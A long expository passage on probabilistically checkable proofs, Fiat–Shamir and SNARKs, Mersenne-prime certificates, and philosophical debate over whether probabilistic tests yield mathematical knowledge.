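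The verifier must also allow for wrong entries in the tables. If either table differs from every valid one in more than 1/20 of its entries, step 1 rejects with probability above 1/20. Otherwise, the four readings in step 2 include a wrong entry with probability at most 4/20, so step 2 still rejects a mismatched pair with probability at least 1/4 − 4/20 = 1/20. Similarly, step 3 rejects a false solution with probability at least 1/2 − 2/20 = 2/5.

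So the verifier reads 12 bits and rejects a false claim with probability at least 5%, whatever the prover wrote. After 270 repetitions, the verifier has read 3,240 bits and the soundness error is below one in a million. These figures don't depend on the number of unknowns.

The encoding, however, is impractically long. With a hundred unknowns, B has 2^10,000 entries, far more than anyone could write down. This is why *Logical strength of complexity theory and a formalization of the PCP theorem* (2014) calls a result of this kind the "exponential PCP theorem". Although the verifier reads few bits, it still has to add up about half of the equations in every repetition.

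### The PCP theorem

According to the PCP theorem, every claim in NP has a probabilistically checkable proof that a verifier can check by tossing O(log n) coins and reading a constant number of bits. The proof's length is therefore polynomial. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra gave a verifier that reads about log n bits, and in the same year Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy reduced this to a constant. Goldreich adds that the number of bits needed for a soundness error of ε grows only as log(1/ε).

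The original proof replaces the linear functions in the Hadamard encoding with low-degree polynomials, like those in the sum-check protocol. These have far fewer variables, so their tables are much shorter. To show that a table comes from such a polynomial, the prover supplies a second table, which gives the polynomial's form along every straight line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it and compares the two tables there. Amireddy and colleagues state that if this test rejects with a small enough probability δ, the first table differs from some low-degree polynomial in at most a fraction 4δ of its entries.

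The entries of these tables are elements of a large field or whole polynomials, but the verifier can read only a few bits. Amireddy and colleagues therefore encode each entry again. For the field elements they use a relative of the Hadamard encoding. Its length grows exponentially with the number of bits encoded, but a field element takes only on the order of log log n bits, so the result is still short. The polynomials along the lines are longer, so Amireddy and colleagues first apply a more compact encoding of their own. Their whole verifier takes about a page of pseudocode, and the proof exists in Lean.

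Earlier versions were much harder to follow. Lance Fortnow, whose work helped lead to the theorem, admits in the Computational Complexity blog post *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he gave up on fully understanding the original proof. He calls Irit Dinur's 2007 proof the most famous case of a better version that came later.

### Dinur's gap amplification

Dinur starts from a problem like three-colouring a map, where the verifier can spot-check a colouring by looking at one border. But if no valid colouring exists, the best attempt may fail at only one border in 17 million. The gap is the share of constraints (here, borders) that fail under the best attempt. Each round of Dinur's construction at least doubles the gap, until it reaches a fixed constant, and enlarges the problem by only a constant factor. Twenty rounds multiply a small gap by about a million.

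*The Quantum PCP Conjecture* (2013) explains how a round works. If the verifier checked t borders at once, it would be about t times as likely to find a bad one. Including every set of t borders would make the problem far too large, so Dinur uses only sets that form a path from country to country. Such paths are relatively few, and because an earlier step makes the map well connected, they still include a bad border often enough.

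The new constraints involve more information, because the prover now has to list the colours of a whole neighbourhood for each country. The last step of the round uses a PCP for each constraint to replace it with several small ones. Since t is fixed, each constraint being replaced has constant size, so even the exponentially long Hadamard construction multiplies the total size by only a constant factor. About log m rounds are enough for a map with m borders, so the final size is polynomial in m.

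### Three bits, or two symbols

The theorem guarantees that a constant number of bits is enough, but it doesn't specify how small that number can be. In 1997 Johan Håstad brought it down to three. His verifier reads three bits and checks only whether their sum is odd or even, with its coin flips determining which it should be. For any ε above zero, a version of this verifier accepts a correct proof with probability at least 1 − ε, and any proof of a false claim with probability at most 1/2 + ε. Unless P = NP, a verifier with such simple checks must have some chance of rejecting a correct proof. If a correct proof always passed, its bits would solve a system of linear equations, and a computer can efficiently determine whether such a system has a solution.

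The result also settled a question about approximation. If a formula is made of clauses such as "a OR b OR NOT c", each with three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) explains that the PCP theorem makes it NP-hard to get within some constant factor of the best assignment. Håstad's theorem shows that this constant is 7/8.

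The Unique Games conjecture concerns a verifier that reads two symbols from a larger alphabet and, for each possible first symbol, accepts exactly one second symbol. It states that for every ε, with a large enough alphabet, such a verifier can accept correct proofs with probability at least 1 − ε and proofs of false claims with probability at most ε. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026, with a certificate in Lean. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, on the proof's main novelty, a recursively built code with its own test.

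### Transparent proofs

A year before the PCP theorem, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) presented a version of the idea in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* as a way to check mathematics. They had in mind proofs too long for any one person to check, such as the computer-assisted proof of the Four Colour Theorem and the classification of the finite simple groups, which one estimate put at 15,000 pages. They proved that for any ε > 0, one can convert a formal proof of length N in time N^(1+ε) into a "transparent" proof that a verifier can check in time (log N)^O(1/ε). A smaller ε gives a shorter transparent proof but a slower check.

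This bound covers the verifier's whole running time, which is too short even to read a long theorem. A dishonest prover could therefore alter one symbol of the statement and prove something irrelevant. To prevent this, the theorem itself must be written in an error-correcting code, so that any two different statements differ in many places. Babai and colleagues expected this to matter in mathematics too, because a self-contained statement has to include its definitions, axioms and rules of logic. They seem to have been right. Sutherland lists a 351-megabyte file that states the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems, along with what they need from Lean's main library.

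If the verifier accepts a transparent proof with more than a small probability, the theorem has a correct proof, although the supplied text may contain errors. A short random procedure can correct these errors one digit at a time.

Babai and colleagues also suggested using the method to check computations, so that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers". Walfish and Blumberg's survey, *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, opens with this sentence and applies it to phones and laptops whose users rent computing power from companies they cannot inspect.

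### What a human reader gains

The method currently offers little to a mathematician with a doubtful proof. It needs a proof in which every step follows explicit rules, which excludes ordinary journal articles and chains of human judgments. Formalizing a proof is usually the hard part, and afterwards a computer can check every line. The fastest full check of the Riemann hypothesis proof took about three and a half hours of total processor time, and the only risk of error came from faulty software or hardware.

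Somebody must also compute and store the encoding. *3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs* (2025) includes a construction whose length is N times a power of log N. If that power were two, a 61.6-gigabyte proof would grow to about 93 terabytes. An encoding of that size could make sense for a proof that many weak verifiers have to check, but not for one that a single workstation can read in minutes.

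A PCP cannot show that the formal statement means what people think it means. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) raises the same worry about Lean, which may verify a different theorem from the one intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had vetted the formal statement beforehand, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent programs to confirm that this was the statement proved. Anyone relying on a PCP would need to take the same precautions.

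Acceptance also does not explain why the theorem holds. The 3,240 bits in the Hadamard construction are sums of randomly selected bits of the proof, and no idea from the proof is recognizable in them. A rejection does not show which line is wrong, because the encoding spreads an error everywhere. Some PCPs are zero-knowledge by design. Those in *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (2026), for example, have nearly linear length, and the verifier checks them by reading a constant number of symbols.

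A complete check by computer can leave readers with this same lack of understanding, so randomness is not the cause. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the paper on the Unique Games conjecture was "impossible to read" without help from AI, although its Lean certificate covers every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but were still looking forward to explanations of its new ideas.

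Sending a verifier terabytes is wasteful when it reads only a few thousand bits. The prover could keep the encoding and send only the requested bits, but then it could adapt its answers to the questions. Babai and colleagues proposed running a separate copy of the prover's program, asking it one of the same questions, chosen at random, and rejecting if the answers differ. Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali later found a cryptographic way to prevent a single prover from adapting its answers.

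## Turning the questioning into a document others can check

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who took part, because an outsider who reads the record can't tell whether the questions came after the messages they tested. Spot checks of a long proof are unreliable if the prover keeps the text to itself, because it can adapt its answers to the questions. Micali (2000) notes in *Computationally Sound Proofs* that a dishonest prover can then succeed with certainty. Sending the verifier the whole text prevents this, but the text takes longer to receive than the original proof. Cryptographic hash functions solve both problems but give a weaker guarantee.

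### Committing to a long proof

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, called the file's hash. There are more files than hashes, so some files must share a hash. Two files that do are called a collision, and nobody has found one for SHA-256. Someone who can only try inputs at random needs about 2^128 attempts to find one.

In 1992 Joe Kilian used a hash tree, an invention of Ralph Merkle's, to commit a prover to a probabilistically checkable proof that it does not send:

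1. The prover cuts the proof into blocks and hashes each of them. It hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. It sends this hash, the root.
2. The verifier tosses its coins and asks for the blocks it wants to read.
3. For each one, the prover sends the block and the hashes needed to recompute the root from it, one for each level of the tree.
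4. The verifier recomputes the root and rejects if it differs from the one it received. Otherwise it checks the bits as usual.

With four blocks a, b, c and d, the prover reveals c by sending c, the hash of d, and the combined hash of a and b. To reveal a different block in c's place, the prover would need a hash collision somewhere between that block and the root. So it has to fix the whole text before it sees any questions.

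Encoding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis might take 93 terabytes, by the rough estimate given earlier. With 32-byte blocks, the tree has 42 levels, and revealing one block takes about 1.4 kilobytes. A verifier that reads 3,000 blocks would receive about 4 megabytes.

### Computing the questions by hashing

Kilian's protocol still requires the prover and verifier to exchange messages. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had shown how to remove the need for a live verifier when all it sends is coin tosses. The prover hashes the claim together with everything it has sent so far, uses the result in place of the coin tosses, and writes the whole exchange to a file. Anyone can later recompute the hashes to confirm that the prover derived the questions correctly.

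The hash also enforces the order of the messages. In the sum-check protocol, for example, each random number now depends on the polynomial it will test, so a prover who changes the polynomial also changes the number. The method fails if the verifier has to keep its coin flips secret, as in the protocol for graphs that are not isomorphic, because the prover can compute the hash and learn them.

However, the prover can now retry in private. An unlucky question would expose a cheating prover in a conversation, but one working alone can discard the attempt, alter its message slightly and hash again. In the sum-check example modulo 101, where the soundness error is just under 5%, about twenty attempts would be enough. An error of 2^−40 is small enough for most conversations, but a computer that makes a billion attempts per second gets through 2^40 of them in under twenty minutes. Guan, Kalai and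 colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, say this is why Flock, a recent proof system that uses Fiat–Shamir, aims for 128 bits of security by default. They need only 40 bits when a verifier is present.

Repetition also needs more care. In the zero-knowledge proof that two graphs are isomorphic, a cheating prover passes each round with probability 1/2. If the prover computes a new hash for every round, it can retry each round until it gets the question it can answer, so passing twenty rounds takes only about forty attempts. The rules must therefore require the prover to prepare all twenty relabelled graphs first and take all twenty questions from a single hash. Cheating then takes about a million attempts, or about 2^128 with 128 graphs.

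Micali combined the hash tree with Fiat–Shamir to get what he called computationally sound proofs. For every theorem, he wanted verification to be far faster than establishing the claim without help. He also wanted the prover to need at most polynomially more time than establishing the claim takes, and he criticized the general protocol for PSPACE as "extremely wasteful of prover resources". A single system covers any claim of the form "this program, run on this input, gives this output after t steps".

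Cryptographers now call such a file a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. An "argument" here is a proof whose soundness is only computational, and "of knowledge" means that whoever made the file must have had the underlying evidence. Guan and colleagues say that people use SNARKs mainly in blockchains.

### What a reader of the file has to assume

A short file of this kind cannot be statistically sound, because false claims have accepting files too. A prover can write 2^1000 false proofs by varying 1,000 bits of the text. If each passes with probability 2^−128, about 2^872 of them pass, and a prover with unlimited computing power would find one. Micali's definition requires only computational soundness, which means that false proofs that pass are "practically impossible to find".

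Composite numbers likewise have liars in the Miller–Rabin test, which are bases that make them pass as prime. The verifier draws the base at random in that test, so the risk of error depends on how common liars are. Here the prover chooses the file, so only the difficulty of finding a bad one protects the reader.

A theorem and a random draw justify trusting Freivalds' test. With a SNARK, an assumption about the hash function takes the place of the draw. Micali proved that his proofs are sound if the hash function is a random oracle, a black box that returns fresh random bits for every new input. This theorem depends on no unproven hypothesis, but it is a conjecture that a real hash function, whose code anyone can read, is an adequate substitute for the oracle.

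This conjecture is the inductive part of the warrant. It would be false if P = NP, because an efficient algorithm could then find an accepting file for a false claim about as easily as a reader can check one. A proof that P ≠ NP would still not show that SHA-256 is secure. Cryptographers trust SHA-256 because they have attacked it for more than twenty years without finding a collision. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) describe this as normal practice in cryptography, where "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

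As with the Baillie–PSW test, the evidence comes from people who were looking for a failure, but it covers only the methods that somebody has thought of. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch publishes notes from about two years earlier on why people believed certain problems were hard. One reason was that many people had failed to find fast algorithms, which Gasarch called "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. For example, researchers thought that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers, took about n² steps. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams solved it in about n^1.9992 steps in October 2026, and other standard conjectures about hardness were disproved within the same few weeks.

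The assumption also concerns what people can do at a particular time. A file that can be shown to date from 2020 remains good evidence if nobody could forge one then, even if people later learn how. For an undated file, the reader has to assume that nobody can forge one today.

### Certificates in the search for Mersenne primes

A Mersenne prime is a prime of the form 2^p − 1. Volunteers in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) look for them using the Fermat test with base 3. If N = 2^p − 1 is prime, then 3^(N−1) mod N is 1, so 3^(N+1) mod N is 9. Since N + 1 is 2^p, the test starts with 3 and squares it p times modulo N. For N = 127, where p is 7, the results are 9, 81, 84, 71, 88, 124 and 9, so 127 passes. For N = 2,047 = 23 × 89, the eleventh and last result is 929, not 9, so 2,047 is composite.

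A result other than 9 proves that N is composite only if the computer made no mistake, and a single faulty squaring could hide a prime. A test can take days, and GIMPS used to have a second volunteer repeat each one. Since 2020 it has mostly used certificates instead, based on a protocol that Krzysztof Pietrzak published in 2018. To show that T squarings turn x into y:

1. The prover sends the midpoint m, the result after T/2 squarings. There are now two claims: that T/2 squarings turn x into m, and that T/2 squarings turn m into y.
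2. The verifier draws a random number r and merges them into one claim, that T/2 squarings turn x^r × m into m^r × y.
3. They treat the new claim in the same way. After several halvings, the verifier does the remaining squarings itself.

For example, modulo 2,047, four squarings turn 3 into 358, with 81 as the midpoint. If r is 5, the new claim is that two squarings turn 1,260 into 947. The verifier squares 1,260 to get 1,175, then squares that to get 947, as claimed. GIMPS software gets r by hashing, so a volunteer can produce the certificate without help.

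In October 2024 GIMPS found the 52nd known Mersenne prime, 2^136,279,841 − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits. Testing a number of this size takes about 136 million squarings. With eight halvings, the verifier needs about 532,000, or 0.4% as many. The certificate consists of the final result and eight midpoints, each 17 megabytes, for a total of about 150 megabytes.

These certificates protect better against faulty hardware than against sabotage. Pietrzak's bound on the soundness error requires that no number other than 1 gives 1 when raised to a small power, but modulo N the square of −1 is 1. Someone who has done the test correctly could therefore report −y instead of y and −m instead of m. If r is odd, the merged claim is then true. If r is even, the merged claim is again wrong only in its sign, so the cheat can try the same trick at the next halving. In the plain form of the protocol given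 above, the wrong sign is accepted after eight halvings 255 times out of 256. A project can guard against this particular trick by checking for results of −9. Hardware errors are practically random and almost never have this form.

When a Fermat test does give 9, GIMPS runs the deterministic Lucas–Lehmer test, because a certificate could only confirm that N had passed a test that some composites also pass. Starting from 4, the computer repeats one step p − 2 times: it squares the number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after division by N. For odd primes p, N is prime exactly when the result is 0. For 127, the sequence is 4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0. On 11 October 2024, a test on a graphics processor in Dublin found that 2^136,279,841 − 1 was probably prime, and a Lucas–Lehmer test on another in San Antonio confirmed that it was prime the next day. Others then repeated the Lucas–Lehmer test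 with different programs. This test takes about as long as the Fermat test, but GIMPS keeps it for the rare numbers that look prime because the subtractions prevent Pietrzak's simple way of merging claims.

### Proving that Lean accepted a proof

A SNARK can also show that a computer has checked a mathematical proof. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh presented zkPi, which does this for theorems in Lean and keeps the proofs secret. It succeeded within 4.5 minutes for 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in the larger library mathlib. The reader receives the statement of the theorem and a short file to check.

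Making a SNARK takes much more computing than the work it proves. On one processor core, Flock needs 19.8 seconds to prove about a million steps of the hash function BLAKE3, which take well under a second to run. Systems that can handle any program usually have a larger overhead. If proving took, say, 10,000 times as long as checking, the three and a half hours of processor time for the Riemann hypothesis proof would become four years, or a day and a half on 1,000 processors. Anyone could then check the SNARK on a phone, but they would have to trust the cryptography as well as Lean.

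### A false proof for any choice of hash function

Researchers had long known that Fiat–Shamir can fail, but the examples were protocols designed to fail. In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov demonstrated a failure in a standard protocol, based on Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol for layered circuits. Their attack uses a circuit that computes the hash function, so the circuit can determine which point the check will use and produce wrong values that agree with the right ones at that point. A better hash function would not help, because the attacker can build that one into the circuit instead.

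They also showed how to rewrite any circuit so that it gives the same outputs as before, but the attacker can get a proof accepted that it produced any output they like. Someone therefore has to inspect how a program is written as well as check what it computes.

The attack works on non-interactive versions of this protocol when an adversary can choose or rewrite the circuit. It does not affect the original interactive version, because the verifier tosses its coins only after the prover has fixed its message. It does not affect GIMPS certificates either, because they always concern a plain series of squarings, which leaves no place to hide a hash function. SNARKs built on other protocols may also be safe, but their users can no longer assume that Fiat–Shamir is sound for every protocol not designed to break it.

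### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-variable clauses can be true, and states that every algorithm for it needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some constant c above zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 takes about

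2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, which is eventually less than 2^(cn) for every c.

Finding a collision in a hash function is also a 3SAT problem, typically with tens of thousands of variables. If the hidden constant in the new algorithm's exponent is 1 and logarithms are base 2, then for n = 65,536 variables both log log n and √(log n) are 4. The exponent is therefore n, and the algorithm saves nothing over trying every assignment. The exponent falls to n/2 only when n reaches 2^256, whereas random search for a collision in SHA-256 takes just 2^128 attempts. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method in today's 3SAT software.

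The refutation therefore does not affect hash-based SNARKs, and statistically sound proofs never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Theorists can also replace the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a 1990 hypothesis that no algorithm can decide formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithm does not contradict this older hypothesis, and many results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under it with a slightly smaller exponent. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

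SNARKs based on elliptic curves are more exposed. Their security depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find s given a point on a curve and the result of adding it to itself s times. For well-chosen 256-bit curves, the best published attacks used to take about 2^128 steps. Guan and colleagues cite a preprint of 28 October 2026 that uses the new 3SAT results to solve the problem in subexponential time. The faster method matters first for very large curves, and users can't determine from the preprint's bound alone whether a 256-bit curve is still safe.

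### The joint statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithms. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so the trust these systems had earned was partly misplaced. The companies wrote that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

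On 2 December, the US National Security Agency had urged a faster move to those standards. The two companies say its announcement referred to their discoveries. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the announcement's wording that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. RSA and the 384-bit curve P-384 might still work as a stopgap.

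If Valsorda is right, the shortest SNARKs are most at risk, because proofs of a few hundred bytes normally depend on elliptic curves of about this strength. Many of these systems start with a setup in which somebody picks a secret number s, publishes a point multiplied by s, s², s³ and so on, and then deletes s. Anyone who recovers s by solving a single discrete logarithm can forge a proof of any claim under that setup. SNARKs use different curves from the ones Valsorda lists, and nobody has said publicly whether the weakness extends to them. A SNARK that demonstrably predates the discovery keeps most of its value, but the companies are withholding the exact dates, so readers can't tell which SNARKs are old enough.

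SNARKs that use only hash functions are probably unaffected. The post-quantum standard ML-DSA hashes each message with a function from the SHA-3 family before signing it. If collisions in that function were easy to find, a signature on one message could also be valid for another, and the standard would not be safe. This reasoning does not cover newer hash functions such as Poseidon, which cryptographers have had less time to attack. Some SNARKs use these functions because they take less computation to prove.

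Freivalds' test and the sum-check protocol don't assume any limit on the prover's computing power, so a verifier that runs them with its own random coins is unaffected when a cryptographic assumption breaks. The Lucas–Lehmer test and a full check in Lean don't depend on cryptography either. Guan and colleagues cite the recent run of broken assumptions as a reason to avoid cryptography when checking AI systems. A verifier that controls the prover's machine can avoid it by rewinding the prover before each question, so that no answer can depend on the others.

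## Judging whether a passed test gives knowledge

A false claim can occasionally pass a check even when the coins are fair and the check relies on no cryptography, so it is unclear whether someone who has run the check knows that the claim is true. In 1976 Michael Rabin reported that 2^400 − 593 had passed the Miller–Rabin test for 100 random bases, which a composite number would do with probability below 10^−60. Two years later Williams and Holte proved that the number is prime. Most mathematicians would say that nobody knew it was prime until then. The philosopher Don Fallis has argued since the 1990s that they have no good reason to say so, and the philosopher Yacin Hamami has tried to give one.

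### Fallis's search for a reason

Mathematicians use random tests to find candidate primes and to make encryption keys, but they add a number to the list of the largest known primes only when somebody has proved deductively that it is prime. The number theorist Carl Pomerance wrote of "a qualitative difference between probabilistic verification and mathematical proof". Yet the proofs mathematicians accept are often far from ideal. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer calculation too long for anyone to check by hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, Fallis also argues that mathematicians sometimes accept proofs with steps that nobody has verified directly.

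Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, looks for an epistemic goal, one concerned with truth and knowledge rather than beauty or funding, that would explain the difference. It would have to exclude the Miller–Rabin test but admit everything mathematicians count as proof, including trial division (dividing n by every number up to its square root).

Fallis argues that avoiding error, the obvious reason to prefer a deductive proof, can instead favor the Miller–Rabin test. People and machines make mistakes, and the test takes far fewer calculations than trial division. His conclusion seems right, but mainly because the test repeats its check, not because it takes fewer calculations. To test 221 by trial division, one divides it by every number from 2 to 14, and only 13 goes in exactly, so a slip in that one division is enough to make 221 look prime. If someone runs the Miller–Rabin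 test with forty random bases, about thirty-nine of them will show that 221 is composite, so a slip in one round makes no difference to the result.

Perhaps knowledge depends on people being able to find and correct errors later. Someone who doubts a proof can check it again, but Fallis points out that this may not reveal an error. Two groups of topologists once announced contradictory results, and experts who examined both proofs could not find a mistake in either. If someone doubts a passed primality test, they can test the number with more random bases, which would very probably expose a composite at once.

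Mathematicians also build on each other's results, so small risks could add up. Fallis answers that deductive proofs carry risks too. The total risk from random tests is easy to bound. If a theorem relied on a thousand numbers, each tested with forty rounds, the chance that at least one composite among them passed all its rounds would be below 10^−21.

A reply to one of Fallis's posts on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics raised a harder case. A program that searches through all possible texts for a proof of some theorem, using a random check with a fixed error rate, will eventually accept a false proof with probability 1. The program can avoid this by checking each successive text more carefully. If the chance of error on the ith text is at most 2^−(20+i), the total risk of accepting a false proof stays below one in a million however long the search lasts.

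The two kinds of method do not differ in whether they provide understanding either. Neither a passed Miller–Rabin test nor trial division explains why a number is prime.

Fallis does find some goals that would separate deductive proofs from random tests. Mathematicians might value deduction for its own sake, or want methods that cannot go wrong if carried out correctly, or that work in every branch of mathematics. He finds these explanations unsatisfying because he had hoped to find an actual benefit of deduction, and because limited scope is no reason to refuse random tests where they do work. He also considers whether mathematicians do best overall by following a simple rule of accepting only deductive proofs. He answers that they are rarely in a hurry, so they could easily add an exception for tests they know to be reliable.

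Aaron Lercher suggested that scientists' needs might explain the preference. Galileo, for example, proved the results he needed about the areas of triangles instead of measuring triangles. Fallis (2002), in *Response to “What Is the Goal of Proof?”*, agrees that proof was easier and more reliable in such cases. For someone who needs primes for encryption, however, the random test seems to be easier and more reliable than proof.

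All these goals belong to individual mathematicians. *Should Mathematicians Play Dice?* (Berry 2019) defends rejecting probabilistic methods on other grounds. Kenny Easwaran argues that probabilistic proofs lack "transferability", an objection that Fallis answered in 2011.

### A proof by DNA

The main example in Fallis's 1997 article, *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof*, is Leonard Adleman's 1994 use of DNA to look for a Hamiltonian path, a route through a network of one-way roads that visits every town exactly once. Short strands of DNA stand for the towns and roads, and join at random into longer strands that stand for routes. Chemical steps then remove every strand whose route does not visit each town exactly once. Any strand that remains gives a route that anyone can check. If none remains, there is probably no such route, but there is a small chance that the right strand never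 formed.

Fallis (1998), in *more on probabilistic proofs*, says that this example avoids a worry about the Miller–Rabin test, which is that the output of a pseudorandom generator may not be random enough for Rabin's theorem to apply. The molecules in the test tube meet by chance, so they need no generator.

One weakness of the DNA example is that its error rate is an empirical estimate, because the chance that a strand fails to form depends on the chemistry. Rabin's theorem, by contrast, limits the share of liars for every composite number. The DNA method is therefore closer to ordinary scientific evidence than the Miller–Rabin test is. Fallis would not object, since he writes in *Consensus vs Indubitability* (1998) that the evidence for a probabilistic method's reliability could be inductive, as it is for laboratory procedures. In *Probabilistic proofs* (1998), he even doubts that anyone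 can calculate an error bound for the Miller–Rabin test, because nobody knows how to compute the probability that a source of random numbers is good enough.

### Coin tosses, computers and a priori knowledge

Knowledge is a priori if its justification does not depend on observation or experiment, and a posteriori if it does. Mathematics is the standard example of a priori knowledge. But someone who accepts a number as prime after a random test relies on two facts about the world, that a particular draw took place and that it was random. Fallis argued in 1997 that this reliance cannot be why mathematicians reject such tests.

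The comparison with computer proofs supports him. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematical knowledge based on a computer proof is essentially empirical, because no mathematician can survey the whole proof. Fallis (1997), in *More on conclusiveness of proofs*, makes a similar point about random tests. Anyone who relies on a computer needs evidence that it added 4 and 3 correctly and, if the program is randomized, that it picked a number at random when it was supposed to. Both depend on facts about machines, so a mathematician who suspends judgement about random tests for this reason should probably do the same about the four-colour theorem.

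A deterministic calculation still differs from a random test, because a computer can print every step of the calculation, and a person with enough time could check the printout without trusting the machine. A log of a random test still requires trust, because the tester might have chosen the bases to get the desired answer. As Randy Pollack put it in the same exchange, "I must watch you flip the coins." Even someone who tests a small number correctly by hand, using a real coin, has to trust that the coin gives random results.

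Fallis (2003), in *Epistemology and the Philosophy of Mathematics (was Mathematical Experiments)*, adds that a passed test is also evidence that a deductive proof exists, since trial division would prove the primality of any prime. A mathematician who relies on a computer proof also has empirical evidence for a proof that nobody has read in full, although the computer has carried that proof out. The coin toss therefore makes the justification a posteriori, but so does relying on an unread computer calculation. Since mathematicians accept the four-colour theorem, whose proof depends on such a calculation, they cannot be rejecting random tests just because they are a posteriori.

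### How often ordinary proofs are wrong

Much of Fallis's case rests on human error, but little good data exists on how common it is in published proofs. Retractions and corrections reveal only errors that somebody has found. Hamami, in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, notes that major journals retract very few papers, although some corrections that change a result appear under headings such as "Errata" or "Comments on".

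Formal verification gives better evidence, because a computer checks every step. Hamami reports that the vast majority of attempts to verify a published proof have succeeded, including those for the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that three such projects each found gaps, which their authors then filled. But these are mostly famous results that experts had already examined closely, so they are weak evidence about the average paper.

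How long an error survives depends on how hard people look. In 2011 Edward Nelson circulated the outline of a proof that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent, and Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk soon found the flaw. Nick Katz, one of the reviewers of Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, found a serious gap in it. But after Alfred Kempe published his proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, eleven years passed before Percy Heawood noticed that it mishandled one subtle case.

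Jonathan Borwein and David Bailey, who promote experimental methods in mathematics, imagine, as an illustration, a one per cent chance that every expert able to follow Wiles's final proof has overlooked the same error. Even an error rate of one in a million would be far higher than the chance that a composite number passes forty rounds of the Miller–Rabin test, which is below 10^−24. The rounds are also independent, whereas human readers tend to miss the same things. If ten readers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting an error, all ten would miss it about once in a thousand times. But Kempe's omitted case was hard for every reader to see, so adding readers helped much less.

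Hamami accepts that proofs and random tests differ in reliability by degree, and that either can be the more reliable. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which people have checked for over two thousand years, is safer than one or two rounds of a random test. For Hamami the real difference is that if a proof contains only repairable mistakes, competent mathematicians will find and repair them all after a finite number of attempts, and the corrected proof will guarantee the theorem. More rounds of a random test never give a guarantee, unless there are so many that the test becomes a deductive proof.

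This difference is real, but its practical value is limited because mathematicians only ever have fallible evidence that the last mistake in a proof is gone. The exception for very long runs has also become important. Hamami imagines testing every number below n, which is impossible for large n. But since the computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026, Miller's test gives a deductive proof with far fewer bases. Someone who has run forty random rounds can then run that test if they want a guarantee. With an interactive proof, the verifier usually can't do this, because they couldn't settle the claim alone.

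### Hamami's lottery argument

Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, published in 2022, gives an argument that does not depend on how often proofs are wrong. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) hold that the owner of a ticket in a fair lottery does not know that it will lose, however long the odds. An owner who knew this could simply assert it, and would have no reason to keep the ticket. The belief that the ticket will lose is called a lottery proposition. The argument goes as follows:

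1. Suppose that someone can know that n is prime just because it passed k rounds of the Miller–Rabin test.
2. This person can also know the theorem that a prime has no witnesses, the bases that show a number to be composite.
3. They can then deduce, and so know, that b is not a witness for n, where b is any base they have not tested.
4. This is a lottery proposition. Imagine a lottery that draws a number below n and pays out if it is a witness. The person would know before the draw that b is a losing number, although their evidence is only probabilistic.
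5. Nobody can know a lottery proposition on probabilistic evidence alone, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Hamami illustrates this with an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black. Someone draws twenty balls, putting each one back, and all twenty are white. If more than three quarters of the balls were black, the chance of this would be less than one in a trillion. Hamami asks whether the person now knows that the next ball will not be black. A reader who says no also has to deny that the person knows all the balls are white.

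The argument applies to other tests too. If AB = C, then ABr = Cr for every vector r. Someone who knew from twenty rounds of Freivalds' test that AB = C would therefore also know that the test would pass for every vector they had not tried.

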